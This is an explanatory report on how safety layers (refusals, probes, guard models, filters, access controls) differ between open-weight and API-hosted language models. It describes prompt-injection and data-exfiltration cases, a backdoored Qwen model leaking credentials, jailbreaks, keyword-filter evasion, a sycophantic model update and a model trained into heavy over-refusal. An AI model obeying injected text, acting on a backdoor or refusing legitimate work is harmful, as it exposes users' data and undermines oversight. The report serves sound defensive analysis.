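# Safety layers in open-weight and API-only AI models: who controls the model and who sets the defaults

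## Weights, APIs and the parties who can add a safety layer

An AI language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, the weights determine what output a model produces from a given input, and training sets their values using many examples. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, consist of about 117 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that is small enough to run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

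The company that trains a model can publish its weights, also called parameters, or keep them private. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. An API-only model stays on servers run by its creator or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another. A safety layer is any component that someone adds, inside the model or around it, to prevent harmful output or actions. People add safety layers to both kinds of model, but who can add or remove them depends on how the model is released.

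### The path of one request

For example, a travel company might build a hotel-booking assistant on another firm's model. A customer asks it to read a hotel's web page and email them the cancellation terms.

The request first goes to a gateway in front of the model, where the travel company's software identifies itself. The gateway authenticates the caller, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts usage for the bill. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, treats this gateway as one of five levels in such a service. The host can add a safety layer here that doesn't examine the text, for example by slowing a caller down, asking who it is, or closing the account.

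Next, the travel company's software assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will process. It contains the company's standing instructions, the customer's message and, once the assistant has fetched it, the hotel's web page. A filter can inspect each piece before the model receives it, which is useful because the model can't reliably keep the pieces apart. The company's instructions should take priority over the customer's, and the customer's over anything on the web page, but Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces that ranking. All three arrive as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives developers' instructions more authority than users' and gives text from tools and web pages none by default. OpenAI trains its models to follow that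 order but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the network transforms repeatedly to produce an answer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model runs, and software with access to them can check them for safety problems. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network transforms activations, and a creator can build a safety layer into them by training. For example, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests. That layer has no separate off switch because it is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic.

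Another filter can hold back the model's reply before the customer sees it. In this example, the reply also calls a tool, a program the model can invoke, to send an email. OpenAI singles out sending an email and deleting a file as actions that may be difficult or impossible to undo. The travel company could allow its email program to write only to the customer's own address, or require a person to approve the email before it is sent. Either restriction works even if every earlier check has failed, because it limits the email program rather than the model's text.

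In-model defences are safety layers that change a model's weights or read its activations. External defences work only on inputs, outputs, tools, permissions or accounts, so someone can add them without access to the weights or activations.

### Guard models, activation probes and adapters

A guard model is a separate model that classifies the main model's inputs or outputs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes it as reading each prompt before the main model does and each reply before the user does. In the hotel example, the guard would receive the text of the web page and classify it. A guard doesn't need access to the main model's internals, so anyone whose software handles the traffic can add one. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), using a comparably capable model to monitor every exchange can add up to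 as much computation as the main model uses.

An activation probe adds little computation because it is a small classifier that reads activations the main model already computes. To make one, engineers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, record the activations at a middle stage, and train the classifier to predict the label. The simplest probe scores each token with a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation, then averages the scores over the prompt. If the average exceeds a chosen threshold, the software runs a safeguard instead of letting the model continue.

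Averaging token scores works poorly when a harmful passage sits inside a very long prompt, because the harmless tokens dilute it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried designs that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch instead. Their best probes spotted requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the larger model reduced the error further, though the error bars are wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic, but it did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

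With a lower threshold, the probe stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests (false refusals). This tradeoff is hard in cybersecurity because a defender testing their own network makes much the same requests as an intruder.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves without altering the original weights. The person running the model can attach it, detach it, or merge it permanently into the main model. A safety adapter is trained to detect or resist harmful requests or injected instructions. Because an adapter is a separate file, the creator of an open-weight model can publish it alongside the weights. API providers also produce adapters for customers through fine-tuning services, which train a model further on the customer's data. Zhou and colleagues count these adapters among a provider's most valuable assets. The customer gets the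 changed behaviour, but the provider keeps the file.

### Creator, host, deployer and end user

Four parties appear throughout this report. The creator trains the model, the host runs it as a service, and the deployer builds it into a product. The end user, such as the customer asking about cancellation terms, uses that product.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) gives a more detailed map of these parties, drawn up after a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub. It lists Meta, with its Llama 3 model, as a creator. Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, both shares files and runs models for others. The research group LMSYS is listed as an adapter because it fine-tuned Llama into a chatbot called Vicuna. Such a group in effect creates a new model, which may or may not keep the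 original's safeguards, and supplies it to deployers.

One organisation or person can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is creator, host and deployer when someone uses ChatGPT. A hobbyist who downloads gpt-oss-20b to a home computer is host, deployer and end user, with no other party between them and the weights. Srikumar and colleagues observe that closed models concentrate the roles in one place, which simplifies accountability but centralises control. They warn that when the roles are spread out, as with open models, responsibilities can be neglected.

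A model can also change each time it passes from one party to another. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested nine commercial hosts serving four Llama models. At 11 of the 31 access points, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. This does not prove that any safeguard was missing, since a host may have compressed the model to save money, but it does mean that a deployer who knows a model's name may not know exactly what is running.

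Safety layers can also be lost when a model is handed over. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports joint guidance for businesses from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring from the provider, whereas open weights often arrive as bare files. A deployer who receives only the files has to do more of the safety work. Deployers who have only API access depend on the provider for some defences. Of the 50 defences for hosted models that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers could add 20 themselves, and the other 30 required the provider to act.

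### Who wants the harm

How well a safety layer works depends on whom it has to stop. "Operator" here means whoever runs or directs the model at the time, which may be the host, the deployer or the end user. There are three common cases.

**The operator is honest but the model errs.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluation found the update to be excessively sycophantic and to encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI then went back to an earlier version. No operator had asked for this behaviour. An honest operator has good reason to keep a safety layer that prevents such errors, provided that the layer exists, works and does not interfere too often.

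**The operator is honest but a third party attacks.** In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the model reads. For example, the hotel's web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the guest's details to some address. Zhou and colleagues trace a similar attack, in which the attacker's page enters the prompt through retrieval and the assistant then sends the prompt's contents to a server that the attacker controls. Defences have improved, but some attacks still succeed. *Exstill* cites OpenAI's own figures for a public testing arena. When attackers had fifteen attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

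A third party can also tamper with the model before the operator receives it. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When the trigger appeared while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. An operator in this position wants protection but may not know that the model has been tampered with.

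**The operator wants the harmful result.** In this case, the safety layer has to work against the person using the model. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They note that someone who holds the model can trivially switch off an external filter. That person can also fine-tune away the refusals that training put into the weights. Hostile operators who use a model through an API have to rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals. One study cited by Zhou and colleagues found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets, some built by jailbreaking public APIs and others on models without safeguards.

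A safety adapter that anyone can detach in a minute is nearly useless against a hostile operator who has the weights, but it may still work well for an honest operator, who has no wish to detach it. People arguing about whether safeguards on open models "work" often fail to distinguish these two cases.

Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, meaning harm from misguided or uninformed actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, although highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. For reckless users and those unable or unwilling to remove safeguards, the safeguards already in place when they receive the model matter most.

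### What "default" means

A default is the configuration a user gets without making a choice. In discussions of AI safety, the word refers to three different arrangements.

A safety layer can be on unless someone removes it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default, so anyone who loads the files gets a model that refuses unsafe requests, and has to do some work to get one that doesn't. Some protections in Google's Gemini API are fixed rules rather than defaults, because the customer can't turn them off. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers, states that the API always blocks content that endangers children, for example, and that no setting changes this.

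Some safety layers are off by default. The same API offers adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, but for Gemini 2.5 and later models they are all off until a developer turns them on. Google justifies this by the safety already built into the model, and suggests that developers adjust the filters only if their application consistently requires it. A writer of video-game dialogue, for example, may want to allow more violent text than a bank would. The filters score text by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be, so a robot punching someone might score higher than a robot slashing someone. Developers who set every filter to its strictest threshold should expect false refusals.

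A safety layer can also be only a recommendation in the documentation. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI tells developers and enterprises that in some contexts they "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its own API. The weights don't include those safeguards, so a developer who doesn't read the model card, or doesn't follow it, gets the model's built-in refusals but none of the protections that OpenAI puts around its hosted models.

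The same safety layer can be optional for one party and fixed for another. Suppose a host follows OpenAI's recommendation to place a guard model in front of gpt-oss, and lets its customers, the deployers, switch it off on request. The guard model was optional for the host, and for deployers it is on unless they ask to remove it. If a deployer leaves it on and gives its own customers no switch, those customers can't turn it off. Describing a model as "safe by default" is therefore incomplete without saying which party's default is meant.

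## Working out who controls a model's internals

The labels "open-weight" and "API-only" describe how a creator releases a model, not what a particular user can do with it. A firm that downloads DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, can read its activations and change its weights, but a firm that uses it through DeepSeek's API can't do either. The safety layers a party can build depend on its access regime, meaning what it can do with the model through the route it uses.

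### Structured access and the release gradient

This way of thinking owes much to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter on how developers deploy AI. Shevlane points out that a file of weights is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool they can use. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He calls this kind of controlled interaction "structured access". It combines controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) with controls on modification, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the controls on use.

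A developer can restrict how a model is used by changing the model itself or by controlling access to it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Vetting keeps the model's medical knowledge intact for other users, but it works only while the developer controls access.

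Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the full system.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replies that open release lets each person use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. Shevlane adds that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules for access, but until they do, the developer sets them alone.

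Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides model release into six levels rather than just open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. With hosted access, users usually type into an interface and read the result, whereas an API may also let them do things such as fine-tune the model. Fully open releases include the training data and other components as well as the weights. A creator can separately decide to gate a hosted, API or downloadable model, which means limiting access to approved people.

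People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at the money, hardware and skill people need to use what a creator has released. It estimates that the graphics processors for running DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000, excluding servers. A small firm that is allowed to download the model may in practice be able to use it only through an API.

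Cost is a weaker barrier to misuse than these figures suggest. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result. People who couldn't have done this themselves can then download the altered model.

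### A procedure for finding out who can do what

The following steps apply to any model, whatever its label.

1. Find the copy of the weights that answers the request, and identify who runs it. The app's name may not settle this. Apple's *Foundation Models*, for example, is a programming framework through which an app can call either a model on the device or a larger one on Apple's servers.
2. Trace the request from the user to that copy, and list every party whose software handles it. Each of them can filter the text, and each may be able to log it.
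3. For each party, check seven powers: reading activations, changing weights, attaching an adapter, filtering traffic, seeing usage, patching the model and withdrawing it.
4. Separate what a party can't do from what it has agreed not to do. A licence may forbid harmful uses of a downloaded model, but as Solaiman observes, a creator can't fully monitor those uses and so has difficulty enforcing it.
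5. Ask what can change without notice. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can conceal content filters, which makes it hard to judge the model underneath, and that hosts can replace the model without telling anyone. Test results should therefore record the route and the date as well as the model's name.

The table gives the usual answers for six regimes. "Holder" means whoever has a copy of the weights, and "vendor" means a company that supplies both the model and the device's operating system.

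| Access regime | Read activations | Change weights | Attach an adapter | Filter traffic | See usage | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's API | Creator | Creator | Creator | Creator; deployer in its own product | Creator; deployer in its own product | Creator | Creator |
| Fine-tuning API | Creator | Creator, using the customer's data | Creator, at the customer's request | Creator; deployer in its own product | Creator, including training data; deployer in its own product | Creator | Creator |
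| Open weights on a third-party host | Host | Host | Host; customer if the host allows it | Host; deployer in its own product | Host; deployer in its own product | Host | Host, from its own service only |
| Gated download | Approved holder | Approved holder | Approved holder | Approved holder | Approved holder; creator knows only whom it approved | Approved holder | Nobody, once downloaded |
| Free download | Any holder | Any holder | Any holder | Any holder | Any holder, for its own copy | Any holder, for its own copy | Nobody, once downloaded |
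| Closed weights on a phone or laptop | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor; app developer in its own app | App developer in its own app; vendor to a limited extent | Vendor, through system updates | Vendor, but only on devices that update |

A creator that serves a model through its own API can use every kind of defence, including activation probes on live traffic, but its customers can use only external defences. Some APIs return the model's scores for possible next tokens, but those aren't enough for a probe. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers send the creator an analysis program, which the creator runs on the model before returning the results. An outside group could test a probe this way without holding the weights.

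A creator that can see how its model is used can also enforce rules that would be hard to build into the model. According to Shevlane, in the early days of the GPT-3 API, OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it prohibited and those it judged case by case. OpenAI would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots. Because it could see the prompts, it could in theory notice if a developer quietly turned a mathematics chatbot into an open-ended one.

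A fine-tuning API complicates this division because the customer can alter the model's behaviour without holding the weights. Solaiman and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning can override the safeguards of closed models even when the customer means no harm. A creator that offers such an API therefore has reason to vet proposed modifications, as Shevlane recommends, and to keep some filters outside the weights, where the customer's training can't change them.

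When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the host has the same powers that the creator has over its own API. It can run a probe, add a safety adapter or place a filter in front of the model. The deployer's code may look almost identical to code for the creator's API, but the host sees the traffic and decides what to block, and the creator may see none of the traffic. Deployers who don't like the host's safeguards can take the same model to another host or run it themselves, which customers of an API-only model can't do.

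With a gated download, the creator controls only who gets the model. Approved recipients can then do anything with it that their hardware permits. Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical control because researchers share files and credentials within their own circles, though it still creates some barrier. A creator can also lose control before any planned release. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

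When anyone can download the weights, there is no longer even an approval step. Tse and colleagues explain that the creator then loses checks on users' identities, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs, because these all depend on controlling the interface between user and model. A provider can also watermark text or images as its servers produce them, but someone running the weights on their own hardware can leave the watermark out. The download includes only the safety layers built into the weights, and the holder can try to remove those too. However, this arrangement also gives an honest holder with enough hardware and skill the most options, including reading activations, training adapters and building any filters they like without asking permission.

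### Patching and withdrawing a model

The regimes differ most clearly after something has gone wrong. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update because it ran the service, and users didn't have to install anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. If someone found a similar fault in those weights, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one. That would make the faulty model harder to find, but it wouldn't reliably stop people from using or sharing copies they already had. As Tse and colleagues put it, a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

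OpenAI's control of the service allowed it to undo the faulty update, but had also allowed it to give everyone that update in the first place. A deployer running downloaded weights keeps the same version until it decides to change, which Solaiman and colleagues count among the benefits of local hosting. However, the deployer has to find and install any updates it wants.

Creators can move down the table but not back up. Z.AI, for instance, first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened an API, and finally published the weights.

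### Closed weights on the user's own device

Some closed models run on hardware that the user owns. Shevlane expected developers to need this arrangement where a connection is unreliable, as in self-driving cars, and he called control over such models "an uphill struggle". A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or design the network so that fine-tuning ruins it. Neither approach gives the developer as much control as keeping the model on a server, and he saw no guarantee that they would stop a well-motivated attacker from recovering the model.

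Apple includes a language model in the operating systems of its phones, tablets and computers. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, gives the model's size as around 3 billion parameters. Apple trained guardrails that check the model's inputs, including the app's instructions and any tool calls, and then its outputs. These guardrails may rely on a guard model stored on the device, but the only evidence for this is the name of a component, ending in "instruct_300m.safety", in an error log posted to Apple's developer forum.

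App developers can add external defences. Apple suggests safety instructions, ready-made prompts for users to choose from, lists of blocked keywords and, for those with the expertise, a separate classifier. Developers can also choose a guardrail setting when they load the model. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers complained that test versions were blocking news summaries and questions about purifying water. One found that the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed the same question about Gondor. The person who wrote Apple's safety guide replied that developers could use a permissive setting to turn the guardrails off when summarising content such as news articles, but warned that the model might still refuse.

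Later posts support that warning. A developer whose health app had worked since early 2026 reported in *Foundation Models*, another forum thread, that every prompt failed after an update to a test version of iOS 27. The permissive setting made no difference, because the guardrail classifier passed the prompts and the model refused them. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer described new guardrail errors in an app already on sale, starting around the release of iOS 26.5. That app asked the model to fill in a fixed data structure, and the permissive setting doesn't apply to that task. These are individual reports, and one concerns unfinished software, but they fit the division in the table, where an app developer can relax Apple's external filter for some tasks but can't change the refusals in the weights.

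Apple can change both the model and its guardrails. Apple's developer reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, lists three versions of the model so far: one for system versions 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Apple delivers them through ordinary system updates, so people get a fix when they update. The page lists no new model for 26.5, so if the developer who saw new errors in that version was right about the cause, Apple can adjust the guardrails without replacing the model.

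For a time, app developers could also change the model's behaviour with adapters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, presented adapter training as a feature of the framework. Training an adapter requires the model's weights, so the toolkit described in Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* included model files that registered developers could run in Python on a Mac or Linux machine. Apple kept control over deployment by requiring developers to get its permission, called an entitlement, to put an adapter into a released app. Developers also had to train a new adapter for each version of the model.

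Apple has since dropped support for adapters as of OS 27, according to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. Apple had listed following a specific policy as one reason to train an adapter. Anyone who used one to enforce a safety policy now has to rely on instructions, filters or a different model.

Contracts prohibit some uses that the software doesn't prevent. Apple's terms include usage limits and age restrictions. The post *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* quotes a legal notice under which users of Apple's command-line tool agree not to "programmatically access or use Apple models" except as expressly permitted. The developer who posted it asked whether an app could use a local connection that the tool provides. Such a notice can prompt a careful developer to ask first, but it does little to stop someone who has decided to ignore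 it.

### One open-weight model by three routes

Suppose the travel company from the hotel example wants to build its booking assistant on DeepSeek v3. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues listed the model as available through DeepSeek's API and through other companies' APIs. The travel company could also download it. It can filter text and restrict the email program whichever route it chooses, but the routes differ in the layers beneath those controls.

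If the company uses DeepSeek's API, it gets whatever refusals DeepSeek has trained into the version it is serving that day, along with any filters and account checks on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could add a probe or an adapter without the company noticing. When the assistant refuses a request, the company may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. It can ask DeepSeek, and it can rerun the same test prompts periodically to see whether the behaviour has changed.

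A model served by a third-party host should have the same trained refusals as the published weights if the host runs those weights unaltered. The audit of commercial hosts by Gao and colleagues is a reason to check this. The company could rent hardware briefly, run the published weights on its test prompts and compare the answers with the host's. It also needs to ask which filters the host applies by default, because DeepSeek's own filters don't come with the weights.

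If the company downloads the model, the trained refusals are the only safety layer that comes with it. The company can examine the model as closely as it likes and add a probe to look for injected instructions in web pages, which neither API would let it do. It also has to supply every filter, log and account check itself.

Suppose researchers find a phrase that, when hidden in a web page, reliably makes the model send guests' details to a stranger. DeepSeek can block the phrase or retrain the model for everyone who uses its API. A third-party host can do the same for its own customers, but DeepSeek can't force it to. If the company runs its own copy, it has to hear about the attack, find or build a fix, and install it. Until then, the limit on who the email program can write to may be all that protects the guests.

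## Dividing the work between the model and the software around it

The travel company from the hotel example wants to stop its assistant from emailing guests' details to a stranger. The model's creator could train the model to ignore instructions in web pages, the host could run a guard model over each page, or the travel company could allow the email program to send only to the customer's own address. These options differ in cost, in what information they can use and in who can remove them.

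The table compares two in-model defences, trained refusals and activation probes, with two external ones.

| | Trained refusals | Activation probe | Guard model | Limits on tools and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | None | Very small | Up to as much again as the main model | Small, unless people approve actions |
| Speed of update | Slow: retrain and redistribute the model | Retrain a small classifier, and again when the model changes | Retrain the guard, or edit its written policy | Edit a rule |
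| Context available | The prompt | The prompt, as the main model processes it | Any text the software passes to it | Identity, past requests, recipient of an email |
| Effect on ordinary performance | Can change any answer | Blocks some legitimate requests | Blocks some legitimate requests and adds delay | Blocks some legitimate actions |
| How someone with the weights removes it | Fine-tuning | Runs the model without it | Runs the model without it | Changes the software, if they control it |

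### What each layer costs

Running a guard model takes a lot of extra computing power because it is a second model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To use less, OpenAI screens content with small, fast classifiers and passes only content on sensitive subjects, such as biology or self-harm, to a larger reviewer called Safety Reasoner. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs the review in the background and intervenes if it finds a problem.

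Safety Reasoner is also quicker to update than a conventional classifier. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Safety Reasoner reads the written policy each time it runs, so staff can edit the text instead. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the real risks. A creator can't adjust the refusals in weights that people have already downloaded.

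A guard model doesn't necessarily have more information about the situation than the main model. If an email asks a guest to confirm a payment, neither model can determine from the text whether the link leads to the hotel or to a thief. Software that manages accounts can check who is making a request, connect requests made days apart and compare the recipient with the customer's address.

Training a defence into a model's weights can worsen answers that have nothing to do with safety, though the loss may be small. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to ignore injected instructions, and its scores on five general tests fell by at most two percentage points.

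Bad training can do much more damage. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained a small model using verdicts from its own guard, Qwen3Guard. When the team rewarded the model only for replies the guard called safe, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if that rate covers the whole set, the model refused well over half of the harmless ones.

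Qwen then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while a separate model classified 86.5% of replies as safe, up from 47.5% before any of this training. However, in the mode where the model reasons before answering, its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, dropped from 55.9% to 51.2%. If the same guard had been used as an ordinary filter, it would not have changed the answers it let through, but it would have used computing power on every request, and anyone running the model could have left it out.

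### Guard models that anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. SecurityWeek reports that Meta released it alongside LlamaFirewall, a tool that coordinates several guard models to detect prompt injections, insecure code and risky plug-in interactions. Meta also offers Prompt Guard 2 22M, a much smaller classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. The 2024 versions of Google's ShieldGemma include guards with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

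Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. To create that label, Qwen split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to call borderline cases unsafe and the other safe. Each pair then labeled the half it hadn't been trained on, and Qwen marked the examples they disagreed about as controversial. A deployer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

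Whether Qwen3Guard does better in loose or strict mode depends on how the test defines harm. Qwen reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On Aegis, another test set, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

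In the published rankings, Qwen's headline average of 90.0 for prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test, but a deployer normally has to choose one mode in advance. The table gives average F1 scores on English tests, including averages for each fixed mode calculated from Qwen's individual results. WildGuard and PolyGuard are two other open guards.

| Guard model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
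| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each test | 90.0 | 83.9 |

With the mode fixed, Qwen3Guard performs about as well as the best of the other models on prompts and still clearly better on replies. Qwen ran these tests on its own product, so deployers should repeat the comparison on their own content.

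Most guards classify a reply only once it is complete, when the user may already have read much of it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token as the main model produces it. The paper *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists an average F1 of 81.0 across six sets of replies for the streaming version with 4 billion parameters. The ordinary version of the same size averages 83.6 on the same sets, so the version that can stop a harmful reply partway through is slightly less accurate.

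OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions, works like Safety Reasoner. The deployer supplies a written policy with the content, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. A video-game forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and the travel company could use it to flag web pages that contain instructions for an AI assistant. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as text-only, with three levels of reasoning effort. It suits deployers whose policies change often or who have few labelled examples. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

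Meta lists *Llama Guard 4 12B* under its Llama 4 licence, while Qwen and OpenAI release their guard models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its external filter

In 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually direct comparison of its reasoning model R1 with and without an external defence. It had released R1 with open weights in January of that year. R1 is now old, but the comparison separates what the weights contributed from what DeepSeek's servers added.

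In DeepSeek's risk-control system, software first compared the user's question with a list of keywords. If it found a match, it sent the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt listing 11 safety standards. V3 judged whether the reply broke any of them, and the system used that judgement to decide whether to withdraw the reply.

DeepSeek tested this on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and then repeated the test with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. GPT-4o classified the answers as safe, unsafe or refused. DeepSeek also ran the test with V3 answering the questions.

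| | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

Jailbreaks almost completely defeated the safeguards in R1's weights, but the external system stopped most of the resulting harm. That system was part of DeepSeek's own service, so people who downloaded R1 got only the behaviour shown in the first row. DeepSeek advised developers to build a similar system and published its review prompt for them to adapt.

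V3 gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the jailbreaks, yet when the same model reviewed its own answers, only 2.3% were still unsafe. A model can apparently recognise an unsafe answer even when it failed to refuse the request, perhaps because the reviewing prompt includes an explicit instruction to look for manipulation.

The test doesn't show how many legitimate requests the system blocked, because all the questions concerned risky subjects. DeepSeek's scoring also favoured refusals in a further test across 50 languages, where a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with risk control, but a system that refused everything would have scored 80%.

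Real attackers also adapt. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay on the R1 paper, calls the safety evaluation thorough but notes that every test was static. An attacker on the live service could try rewording a question until it contained none of the listed keywords, and then V3 would never review the reply.

### What a second filter adds

Suppose a service runs two filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests, and blocks anything that either one flags. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the harmful requests that the first missed, so 1% of all harmful requests get past both. If the second instead misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both.

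Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because the second filter misses 10% overall in both cases. The service has to test the second filter on the requests that the first one missed. The filters' errors are likely to overlap if they learned from the same examples or follow the same policy.

The DeepSeek results give a rough idea of how much overlap there can be. External risk control reduced R1's share of unsafe answers to about a twentieth of its level without it on jailbreaks, but only to about a third on ordinary risky questions, so it was a much better backup against jailbreaks.

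In DeepSeek's and OpenAI's systems, unlike in this example, the first stage chooses what the second will examine, so the service intervenes only if both stages flag something. If each stage independently catches 90% of harmful requests, the two together catch only 81%. The first stage therefore needs to catch nearly every harmful request, even if it raises many false alarms, and OpenAI sets up its small classifiers this way.

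### Why rare harms cause many false refusals

A low error rate can still produce many false refusals when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will block 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 11 of every 12 blocked requests will be legitimate.

A slower reviewer can reduce this problem. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false alarms, the service stops 81 harmful requests and blocks about 50 legitimate ones. The reviewer reads only about 1,090 of the million requests.

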